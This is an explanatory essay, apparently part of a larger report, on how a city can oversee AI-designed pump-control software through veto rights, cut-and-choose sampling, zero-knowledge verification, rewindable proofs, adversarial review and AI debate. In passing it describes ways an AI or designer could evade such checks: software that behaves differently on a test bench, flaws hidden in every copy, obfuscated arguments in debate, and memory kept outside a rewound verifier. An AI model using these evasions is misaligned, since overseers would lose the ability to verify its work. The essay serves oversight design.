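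A designer may sometimes give up part of its advantage voluntarily. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) consider a proposer that doesn't know the reviewer's ideal and can offer a menu instead of a single proposal. If lower ideals are more likely than higher ones across the range between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal, the proposer does best to offer that whole range. In the city's case, the designer would submit a program with an adjustable pressure setting from 0 to 10, and the reviewer would set it to 3. But the designer offers less choice when it thinks the reviewer is more likely to share its preferences, so the city can't count on getting a menu unless it requires one.

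### Vetoes by language models

Current AI models can be good at refusing bad offers but poor at making acceptable ones. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model represent each of three groups in turn and told it to win as many points as possible for the group it was representing. One group's representative publicly requested a plan, another group's representative chose the only plan put to a vote, and then all three voted. In the main experiments, if any representative voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

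In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, who controlled the ballot, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. The first could have offered another available plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given its own group 16 points more than the fallback and left the others better off too.

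The final experiment used 60 such games, played by Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had four plans: the fallback, two that helped everyone, and one that gave the proposer its highest payoff but harmed the representative making the request. Ali ran each game with two copies of the proposer. Both got the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the plan needed three yes votes, but only one was shown how many groups would gain from each plan.

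| | Without the counts | With the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Offers that helped everyone, all approved | 6 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Offers that harmed one group, all vetoed | 54 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

The representative who stood to lose vetoed all 83 harmful offers, but most of the possible agreements never came to a vote. Choosing a plan at random would have produced a mutually beneficial offer half the time. The proposer with the counts did about as well as that, and the one without them did far worse. The estimated gain from showing the counts was 41.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5.

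In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer that knows everyone's payoffs makes the most favorable offer that will pass. The Qwen proposer was given all the payoffs but still made 54 offers that failed, so its own group lost points too.

Ali also compared voting rules, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups had conflicting interests but one plan would help everyone. There were 24 offers under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 passed, and all of them harmed at least one group. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. The veto prevented the harm, but it left the groups with the fallback in the other 22 cases.

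The experiments are much simpler than a software review. As Ali notes, the same model played all the roles within each study, the payoffs were known, and the proposer made one final offer from a fixed menu. Voters were also told exactly how their payoff compared with the fallback, which a reviewer reading pump software would have to work out and might not be able to. Ali had also screened the Qwen model, requiring it to reject all six losing offers in a test, so its perfect record of vetoes is less surprising. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at anticipating a veto.

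AI agents differ widely in how well they refuse requests. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 negotiations among fifteen agents, in which one agent asked for money and another had instructions to keep its $100. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, while which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. The agents that lost least tended to turn down the first request. The city should therefore test how the competitor's AI responds to pressure to approve, and test it again after any retraining, since Sadab and colleagues found that training can make an agent either firmer or weaker.

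### Letting the reviewer put forward an alternative

In all 60 of the final Qwen games, the representative facing a loss had requested a plan that would have helped everyone. Ali did not run a version that automatically put this request to a vote, but he points out that it would have put such a plan on the ballot every time. This is a reason to give the reviewer a right to propose as well as a veto.

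The right to propose helps only if the reviewer uses it well. In the GPT-4.1 games under unanimity, the other representatives made 24 counteroffers, and none was the plan that would have helped everyone.

Giving the reviewer the right to propose also makes its bias matter more. When the reviewer proposes and the designer can only accept or refuse, the outcome in the pump example is 3 whether the fallback is 0, 2 or −2, so the residents no longer need a good fallback. But they get 3 only because the reviewer wants 3. A reviewer that wanted 1 would propose 1, and with a fallback of 0 the designer would accept it.

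Competition from the reviewer may also discourage the designer. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) contrasts a team that helps a company's headquarters understand a division's proposals with a team that develops rival ones. Better understanding can encourage the division to work harder, because more of its proposals get approved, up to the point where headquarters would approve even those it can't evaluate. Earlier work by Aghion and Tirole suggests that the threat of a rival proposal can discourage the division's effort.

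The biggest difficulty is that a counterproposal may be another program that nobody can fully check. In Ali's games, the requested plan was one of four with known payoffs. If the competitor writes new pump software, the city needs someone else to review it. The original designer's company could do this, but it would have the same commercial reason to block a good program.

A narrower right would avoid much of this. The city could let the competitor propose changes to the program's existing settings, such as a lower maximum pressure, but not add code. The designer would have to accept the change or explain publicly why not, and if the two could not agree, the old controller would stay. Changing a setting can still do harm, for instance if a lower maximum leaves the top floors without water, but the city's engineers have a much better chance of checking one number than a whole new program.

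## Checking randomly chosen copies (cut-and-choose)

A reviewer that can't inspect everything can inspect a random sample, as long as the designer can't predict the sample. Cryptographers call this *cut-and-choose*, after the rule for sharing a cake. One party prepares several items, and the other chooses which to inspect.

Suppose the city needs new controller units for ten pumping stations. The competitor has already approved the AI's design, and the AI's company will build the units. The competitor now worries that some of them might differ from the approved design, so the city orders 20 and proceeds as follows:

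1. The company hands over all 20 units, numbered and sealed, and can't alter them afterwards.
2. The competitor draws ten numbers at random.
3. It opens those ten units and compares their circuitry and software with the specification, which here is the approved design.
4. If all ten match, the city installs the other ten. If any unit fails, the city rejects the whole batch and keeps the old controllers.

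The company must hand over the units before the draw. If it knew in advance which ten would be drawn, it could build those correctly and tamper with the rest, and the inspection would find nothing.

For digital items, a cryptographic *commitment* replaces the seal. It is a short code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. *Secure Computation Framework for Multiple Data Providers Against Malicious Adversaries* (2020) describes a procedure in which the maker sends a commitment for every item before the checker chooses which ones the maker must open. If any opened item is wrong, the checker stops.

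A commitment also has to fix how the item will behave in use. *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2007) describes an attack in which the maker prepares encrypted programs that open correctly with one set of keys and incorrectly with another, then supplies the good keys for inspection and the bad ones for use. Similarly, a maker could build a pump controller that runs the approved software on a test bench and different software once it detects a pump.

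In Lindell and Pinkas's protocol, the two parties make the random choice together through a form of coin tossing. The city could hold a public lottery, which would also stop the competitor and the company from agreeing on which units to leave sealed.

### The odds of detection and the size of the penalty

If m of N units are bad and the reviewer opens k of them, the chance that it opens only good ones is

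C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 units, 3 bad and 10 opened, this is 19,448 / 184,756, or 10.5%. The same figure comes from asking how likely it is that all three bad units are among the ten left sealed: 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18. With only one bad unit, the chance of missing it is 50%.

A 50% chance of detection may still be enough to deter cheating. Let d be the chance of detection, G what the company gains if the bad units go into service, and L what it loses if the reviewer finds one. Cheating then brings the company (1 − d)G − dL on average, compared with nothing for honesty. It doesn't pay if

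dL ≥ (1 − d)G

so the penalty must be at least (1 − d)/d times the gain. The table applies this rule to 20 units with 10 opened.

| Bad units | Chance of finding none | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 × gain |
| 2 | 23.7% | 0.31 × gain |
| 3 | 10.5% | 0.12 × gain |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.005 × gain |

If each bad unit is worth the same to the company, a single bad unit is the hardest to deter, so a penalty large enough to deter one also deters several. Three bad units would need a larger penalty only if together they were worth more than 8.5 times as much as one. This could happen if, for example, the company needed to control three stations at once to cut off a district.

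Sometimes no penalty is large enough, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the gain from one bad unit is ten times the largest penalty the city can impose. The chance of detection must then be at least 10/11, or about 91%. To get ten usable units, the city would have to order 110 and open 100.

Accidental defects complicate the penalty. If 1% of a careful company's units have such defects, a sample of ten will contain at least one defective unit 9.6% of the time. The city may be right to reject that batch, but a heavy fine would punish the company for bad luck. The city could impose the fine only for differences that are very unlikely to be accidental, such as added code. The company would then have a reason to disguise tampering as ordinary defects, and the chance of detection in the formula would have to count only tampering that the city could recognize.

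### Lessons from scrambled circuits

Cryptographers have studied cut-and-choose most closely in *two-party computation*, where two parties compute a result from private information without showing it to each other. For example, two companies may want to learn which made the lower bid without revealing either bid. In Yao's method, one company writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logical steps, scrambles it by encryption and sends it to the other. The second company can run the scrambled circuit but can't see what the circuit computes, so the first could send one that always outputs the first company as the winner.

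The traditional remedy was for the maker to send many scrambled circuits and for the receiver to open half of them and run the rest. Lindell and Pinkas showed that a naive version isn't secure, and they gave the first full proof for a version that is. If the circuits the receiver runs give different answers, it knows that the maker cheated, but it has to carry on and accept the majority answer because stopping could reveal part of its secret. For example, the maker could build one bad circuit that gives a wrong answer only if the first digit of the receiver's secret is 0. Whether the receiver stopped would then reveal that digit.

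Under the majority rule, a cheater succeeds only if most of the unopened circuits are bad and all the opened ones are good. A later protocol by Lindell and Pinkas (2011) limits the chance of this to 2^(−0.311s) for s circuits, so adding about three circuits halves the risk. Reducing the risk to 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion, takes 128 circuits. Other researchers reduced this to 125 by opening 60% of the circuits instead of half.

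*Fast Cut-and-Choose Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2013) brought the number of circuits down to 40. In its protocol, the receiver flips a separate coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it or run it. If the circuits it runs give different answers, the receiver can use those answers as proof of cheating in a further computation, which gives it the maker's private input. It then works out the correct answer itself, and the maker never learns that this happened. A cheating maker can therefore succeed only if the receiver opens every good circuit and runs every bad one. With s circuits, the maker would have to guess all s coin flips, which has a chance of 2^(−s), so each additional circuit halves the risk.

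The city's response to disagreement also affects how many bad units the company needs. Suppose the ten installed controllers all calculate settings for the whole network. If the city follows the majority, the company needs six bad units, and the chance that none of them is among the ten opened is about 1 in 185. If the city instead returns to the old controller whenever any two units disagree, the company needs all ten installed units to be bad, and the chance that inspection misses them all is 1 in 184,756. But the stricter rule also lets a single bad unit force the city back to the old controller, which makes it a bad choice if that controller is close to failing.

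Most commercial arrangements don't need odds as low as one in a trillion. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, defined a *covert adversary* as one that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and political institutions, which can't risk the embarrassment. Their protocols detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, called the *deterrence factor*. Opening one of two circuits at random gives ε = 1/2, and opening nine of ten gives ε = 9/10. By the penalty rule above, the first deters a cheater whose loss if caught would at least equal its gain, and the second works even if the loss is only a ninth of the gain.

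The definition measures the chance of detection per attempt to cheat. A party that cheats in only 1% of its dealings can be caught in at most 1% of them, but it still faces the full risk of detection each time it cheats. Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol never accuse an honest party, which is easier to ensure with exact digital checks than with factory-built controllers.

Lindell's method provides strong deterrence with fairly few circuits. Eight circuits give a 99% chance of detection, where an earlier protocol needed 24, and 11 circuits give 99.9%. Parties that repeat the same computation many times now need fewer resources per run, because they can spread the checks over all the runs. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of these protocols, finds that protecting against active cheating still takes much more resources than running Yao's method between parties that follow the rules.

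### Instruments that neither side trusts

The competitor might inspect the controllers with equipment that the designer's company doesn't trust, or the company might refuse to let a rival see its circuitry. Arms inspectors face a more extreme version of this problem when they try to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, because the host country won't let them learn how it is built. The host fears that the inspectors' detectors would record secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host's would be rigged.

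In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two objects without measuring anything secret. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts their marbles. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the two totals match. He can't work out how many marbles the bags held, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have missed it only one time in ten.

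For warheads, bubbles that neutrons produce in a detector take the place of the marbles. Before the inspection, the host shines a neutron beam through a warhead and works out how many neutrons reach each point behind it. It then secretly loads each detector with the bubbles that the warhead will keep from forming. During the inspection, a real warhead should bring every detector up to the same total, which is the number of bubbles the beam would produce with nothing in its way. The inspector sees only this uniform count and its random noise.

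The host could instead prepare a negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which loaded detectors go behind each object, one of which is a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. With one reference and one test object, a cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

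In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) use random choice to check the detectors too. The host makes the detectors, and the inspector picks some at random to use and can take the others home to test. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with, and each side measures the beam with its own instrument.

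Philippe and colleagues also calculate the host's best chance of cheating. Suppose there are n objects, one of them the reference, and a mismatched negative passes the test with probability at most β. The host does best by making all the other objects fake and preparing fake negatives for them. The one true negative lands behind the reference with probability 1/n, and then everything matches. Otherwise, the host depends on an error in the test. Its total chance of escape is at most

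1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β = 0.1, the chance of escape is 0.19. Under the penalty rule, that would deter a host whose potential loss is at least 0.23 times its potential gain. Further rounds reduce the chance of escape.

In a first experiment, researchers used blocks of aluminum and steel under a hood in place of warheads. They tested one object identical to the reference and four with altered patterns, measuring each ten times. The method confirmed that the identical object matched the reference and could detect objects that differed significantly from it.

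*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review from Sandia National Laboratories (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), describes the inspector's last-minute choice as one of the proposal's most important features. But repetition is much slower and riskier with warheads than with computer messages, because each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours and even one failed test might reveal part of the secret. The reviewers also point out that passing every test proves only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted reference they could all be equivalent to an empty container. Glaser and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile, reasoning that a country would be very unlikely to deploy a fake.

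### Identical copies of a flawed design

The check on the pump controllers also depends on the approved design being sound. Opening the units shows only whether the company built what the competitor approved. If that design lets pressure drop in the poor district, the district will lose its water even if all 20 units match the design perfectly.

For software alone, the procedure adds almost nothing. Digital copies are identical, so the competitor learns no more from opening ten than from opening one. A commitment to the approved file is enough to check that each station received the right program.

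A random sample can help check a design only if the design has many parts. The competitor might divide the pump program into 200 parts and study 20 of them closely. But a designer needs only one bad part, and the competitor would have a 10% chance of picking it. To deter the designer, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least nine times the gain from succeeding. Some flaws also arise only from the way sound parts work together, so inspecting individual parts would miss them.

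Alternatively, the city could ask the AI for 20 separate programs, let the competitor study ten, and then install one of the ten the competitor hadn't studied. This resembles the scrambled circuits, where the receiver uses items it never opened. The AI would risk detection if it put a recognizable flaw in several programs. It would risk much less with a flaw the competitor was unlikely to recognize, even if it put that flaw in all 20.

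The figures so far assume that opening a bad item always exposes it. If close study finds the flaw only half the time, the chance of missing all three bad items among 20 rises from 10.5% to 41%, and the chance of missing a single bad item rises from 50% to 75%. So this approach works best where a check is reliable but too expensive to repeat on every item. Sampling also needs a specification that excludes the harm.

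### Spot checks on an AI that the reviewer can rewind

Spot checks suit long computations better than they suit copies of a program, because a long computation has many distinct steps. Suppose the city will accept the pump program only if it keeps pressure adequate in more than half of 67 million simulated situations. (A real standard would be much stricter.) Running the detailed simulator on each situation takes a lot of computation. The designer's AI reports that it has run them all and that the program passed.

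*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to check such a report with very few simulator runs. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, a weak verifier asks a powerful AI, called the prover, a series of questions. The verifier can return the prover to an earlier state and continue from there, much as a player reloads a saved game. Unlike debate, the method doesn't assume that one of two AIs is telling the truth.

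The AI first settles on a complete record of its computation, including an answer for each simulated situation. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks for one entry in the record, then restores the saved state before asking for another. The AI answers each question without knowing about the others, so it can't adjust its answers based on what earlier questions revealed about the verifier's checks. Restoring the saved state serves the same purpose as the seals on the controllers, and the AI never has to send the full record or make a cryptographic commitment to it.

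A small sample would normally be likely to miss a single false step in a long record. The AI must therefore write the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places. A small sample is then likely to reveal an inconsistency anywhere in the calculation.

The verifier can't determine from the code whether the simulator gave the answers in the record. Checking this requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the simulator's answers change. Suppose the program keeps pressure adequate in only 20% of situations. To report that it does so in a majority, the AI must falsify at least 30% of the answers. If the verifier reruns 80 situations chosen at random, the chance that it picks none of the false ones is 0.7^80, or less than one in a trillion.

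The number of checks depends on how close the result is and hardly at all on the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues tested this by replacing the simulator with a small program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image. The computation was a majority vote over 2^8 to 2^26 (about 67 million) such guesses. The verifier needed a median of about 76 guesses at every size, even when computing the result directly would have taken all 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below 2^(−40).

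The verifier saved time only on the largest computations. At 2^26 guesses, it took about an eighth as long as direct computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. For these runs, the researchers had computed the guesses in advance and looked them up. With a slow simulator, the verifier should save time on much smaller computations.

The experiment was also an easy case. Guan and colleagues picked images whose votes weren't close, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover, by sampling guesses itself. The method is meant for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

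Many safety questions aren't robust. If the program really passed in 49.9% of situations, the AI would need to falsify only about 0.1% of the answers, and the verifier would need about 28,000 checks to get the same assurance. If the city's rule is that no main may burst in any of the 67 million situations, one false answer can change the result, and sampling gives almost no protection. The method is much better suited to questions about typical performance than to questions about rare disasters.

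It also fails if the AI has any memory that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI that can save a note to an outside file could record each question and adjust its later answers. The verifier therefore has to control the whole machine, but the designer's company is unlikely to give a competitor that control over its best AI. The company might agree to run the AI on an isolated computer that the city controls.

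Where the verifier does have that control, rewinding has advantages over cryptography. In a separate test on an ordinary computation, the prover ran about twice as fast with rewinding as with a leading cryptographic proof system. Rewinding also doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI is now testing such assumptions.

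### Dividing and choosing protects only the participants

In the cake-sharing form of cut-and-choose, one party divides the cake and the other chooses which piece to take, rather than which item to inspect. Each party can secure at least half by its own measure. Suppose each party's values for any two pieces that make up the whole add up to 1. The divider can cut two pieces that are each worth 1/2 to her, so she gets 1/2 whichever one the chooser leaves. If the chooser values one piece at v, he values the other at 1 − v, so at least one is worth 1/2 or more to him, and he takes that one. Neither party has to trust the other or know the other's values.

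The textbook definition in Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures* guarantees each player a satisfactory piece even if the other players collude, but it doesn't cover the residents, because they aren't players.

For example, the city might let the two companies divide the contract for servicing its pumps. The designer's company draws up two packages of work, and the competitor picks one. Each company values the whole contract at 100. The last column shows how much the residents gain or lose compared with the present service.

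| Division of the work | Designer's company | Competitor | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company services everything in its own districts | 50 | 60 | +20 |
| One services the pumps and the other the alarms, and nobody tests them together | 50 | 70 | −40 |

Both divisions give each company at least half by its own measure. The designer's company has no reason to prefer the first division, and the competitor does better under the second, which harms the residents. Changing the numbers in the last column would not affect either company's choice.

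The city could give residents the same guarantee as the companies by choosing on their behalf, but only if it knew what each package was worth to them. It can't judge that for AI-designed software, which is why it needs a reviewer.

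## Review by an opponent who must show the flaw

Opening sample units can't reveal a flaw that every copy shares, so someone has to study the design itself. The city can ask the competitor to do this and let it block the program only by demonstrating a flaw that other people can reproduce.

### From access to ruling

The review might run as follows:

1. The designer's company gives the city a frozen copy of the program, with its source code, its test records and the simulator used to develop it. The competitor may read and run all of it.
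2. The competitor has 60 days to object. If it doesn't, the city installs the program.
3. An objection states the conditions under which the program fails and the harm that follows, and includes everything another person needs to reproduce the failure.
4. The designer's company has 14 days to answer. It can argue that the failure doesn't reproduce, that the conditions can't arise or that the result is harmless. It can also repair the program, in which case the competitor gets more time to study the changes.
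5. An engineer whom neither company employs reruns the demonstration, and the city decides whether the harm is serious enough to keep the program out. If it is, the old controller stays.

For example, the competitor might submit a recording of sensor readings with one tank's level gauge stuck at 80% on a hot afternoon. When the engineer feeds the recording into the simulator, the program shuts off two pumps and the hillside streets lose pressure for three hours. The engineer can replay this in minutes without understanding the rest of the program. The designer's company might answer that an alarm would warn the operators first, and the engineer can check that claim too.

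The procedure relies on the fact that one failed run is enough to show that a program is unsafe, while thousands of successful runs don't show that it is safe. The city can therefore judge the competitor's objection much more easily than it can judge the program.

### Who decides

If the competitor can veto a program without explaining why, it decides alone. It can block the program because it strongly suspects a flaw or because it wants the contract for itself, and the city can't tell which. If the competitor has to show the flaw, the engineer and the city make the final decision.

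Requiring the competitor to demonstrate a flaw makes it harder to veto a program on a pretext, but it also lets some flawed programs through. Suppose the competitor would notice 80% of serious flaws but could demonstrate only three quarters of those. A veto that needed no explanation could stop up to 80% of the flawed programs, while one that required a demonstration could stop only 60%.

The engineer determines whether the failure occurs, which a rerun usually settles. The city decides whether three hours without pressure matters more than a lower electricity bill, because that is a judgment about the residents' interests and neither company should make it for them.

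The city also has to decide in advance what happens if the engineer can't settle the matter. It can side with the competitor if the old controller is in good repair, but not if the old controller is about to fail. A suspicion without a demonstration could still have some effect, such as obliging the designer's company to pay for further tests of the suspect part.

### When rivals bring out the truth

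Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study what happens when interested parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. They find that a well-informed and shrewd decision-maker may not need competition between those parties. Suppose the city knows that the designer's company tested its program under drought conditions. If the company doesn't produce the result, the city can assume it was the worst possible. The company then does better to publish any result except the worst one, so the city can work out the result even when the company withholds it.

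But the city would have to know that the test existed and what the company stood to gain from hiding it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even remove the need for this knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the condition as follows: all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. This condition is closely related to coverage. If the program lets pressure drop in the poor district and neither company gains by publicizing it, the result gives the residents no assurance that the problem will be revealed.

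The evidence must also be hard to fake. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on opposed parties when they are well informed and would lose more by misreporting than they could gain. Requiring a reproducible demonstration helps, since a demonstration of a made-up flaw will usually fail when the engineer reruns it.

Rivalry can even reduce disclosure if each side can give evidence only about its own product. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that can each reveal which patients its drug works for or say nothing. Each drug works well for a fifth of patients. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work for them. The table shows the share of patients who buy each company's drug.

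| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1: 20%, company 2: 40% | 34% each |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed the facts, but each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could also test the other's drug, each would gain by publishing the results, and full disclosure would become an equilibrium. The city's competitor likewise needs access to the designer's program, because it could not expose the flaw with evidence about its own product.

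Adding a second party can also leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, even if the two parties have opposing interests. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study parties that face costs such as legal fees or the exposure of trade secrets when they disclose evidence. Each party expects the other's evidence to move the decision-maker's belief toward the truth anyway, so it has less to gain from disclosing its own. If concealing evidence costs money instead, the effect reverses, and each party's disclosure encourages the other's.

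The city can use this result when it writes the rules. To make disclosure more attractive than silence, it could fine the designer's company for withholding test records and refund the competitor's costs when an objection succeeds.

### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

These results concern evidence the parties already have, but someone first has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that it can be easier to motivate two partisans than one neutral investigator, because the neutral investigator's findings for opposite sides cancel out.

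Suppose a city is testing the program in one district. The city will install it everywhere if it sees only evidence of a benefit, drop it if it sees only evidence of a flaw, and continue the test if it sees both or neither. The city can't verify how hard an investigator searched, so it bases pay on its own decision. A neutral investigator who finds both a benefit and a flaw then earns the same as one who never looked, because the test continues in either case.

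Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model in a form that is easy to calculate. Searching for either kind of evidence costs K and succeeds with probability x. The city pays each advocate only if it decides that advocate's way, which happens when the advocate finds something and the opponent doesn't. To make the search worthwhile, the reward must be at least

K / [x(1 − x)]

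Now suppose the city hires one neutral investigator and pays a reward W if the evidence leads it either to install the program or to drop it. Searching both sides brings the investigator 2x(1 − x)W − 2K on average, and searching only one brings xW − K. The investigator searches both sides only if W is at least

K / [x(1 − 2x)]

The table shows what the city pays on average for both searches if each costs $10,000.

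| Chance that a search succeeds | Two advocates | One neutral investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20,000 | $26,700 |
| 30% | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% or more | $20,000 | No reward works |

At 50%, the second search is as likely to cancel a finding as to add one, so it doesn't raise the investigator's chance of a reward. The table also assumes that the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator who could stop after finding something would always do so, because a second finding could only cancel the first.

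Partisans have less of an advantage when anyone can reproduce the evidence, because the city could then pay a neutral investigator for each demonstrated finding instead of for the decision. With a 30% chance of success, $33,300 per finding would be enough, and the city would again pay about $20,000 on average. So the argument for partisans applies best to evidence that is hard to define in a contract, such as signs of slow pipe wear. For crashes and pressure failures, the competitor's main advantages are that it knows pump controls well and already has its own reasons to look.

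In this model, nobody can conceal what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008), an adviser can, and one whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to gather information but reveals less of it. Even so, the decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. The competitor may search hard and report every flaw, but it won't report the tests that the program passed, so the designer's company has to supply those.

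The order of the searches also matters. Beniers and colleagues show that if both advocates search at the same time over two periods, an early discovery by one weakens the other's incentive to continue, so the city has to pay extra to keep both working. If one advocate goes first, the city can set the second one's reward based on what the first has found, and it doesn't need to overpay either advocate. But the decision then takes longer, or each side gets less time to search. In the pump review, the designer's company goes first, handing over its evidence before the competitor starts work.

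### Debate between AIs

AI debate is the formal method most similar to this procedure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AIs break a difficult question into smaller ones until they reach a disagreement that a person can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would fit the pump program well. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, where the function calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The human judge then only has to check which version is installed.

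In theory, a debate between two AIs with unlimited computing power lets a judge with very little computing power settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the direct calculation would take far too long. But this assumes that one of the two AIs argues for the correct answer. Guan and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, because people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI.

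The assumption is reasonable only if the rival reviewer would lose from any flaw and could not do better through a side deal. Otherwise, both sides may defend the same false answer.

Even an honest debater can lose. In the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones so that neither side can find the false one. For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A quick test tells both sides that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. To win, the honest debater must identify a range that does, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

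The designer's company could do something similar by dividing "the program is safe" into thousands of claims about individual modules. The competitor might be nearly certain that one is false but unable to say which, so the program would pass under a rule that accepts only demonstrated flaws.

An earlier version of debate, from 2024, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge every step. For a large program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

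In the 2025 version, *Prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the reviewer, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and the prover gets a larger reward the further off the probability was.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate was off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without using much more computing than the prover, as long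 as each step has only a few subclaims.

An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that a majority do so has ρ = 4, and a few flawed studies would not overturn it.

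Claims about safety are often much less stable. "The pressure holds in all 1,000 conditions" has ρ = 1,000, because one failure refutes it. The prover could instead combine conditions in pairs, which lowers ρ to 2 at each step but takes ten levels to cover 1,024 conditions. With d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which here is 1/2,048. The estimator may need a very large amount of computing to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones by such a small margin.

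If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. The likely error is therefore a wrongful veto and not a missed flaw. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which a revision of July 2026 corrects.)

The city can use the idea without the mathematics. It could let the competitor name modules it doubts, with a probability of failure for each, and require the designer's company to provide tests for those rated most likely to fail. If the competitor called everything doubtful, the designer's company could first test the modules whose estimates looked most exaggerated, and the city would soon learn how seriously to take the competitor's doubts.

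### How well AI reviewers find flaws

AI reviewers can already produce evidence that others can check, but they miss many flaws. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches (code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers used stricter tests and a further check of each label to class 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

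Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. The table shows the share of wrong patches they accepted.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
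| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

The reviewers were far less likely to reject a correct patch than to accept a wrong one. More effort helped, although for Opus nearly all of the improvement came between the low and medium settings. The most expensive setting averaged 12 cents per review, so a city could easily afford many reviews. But models that tend to miss the same flaws would catch fewer of them than the same number of independent reviewers.

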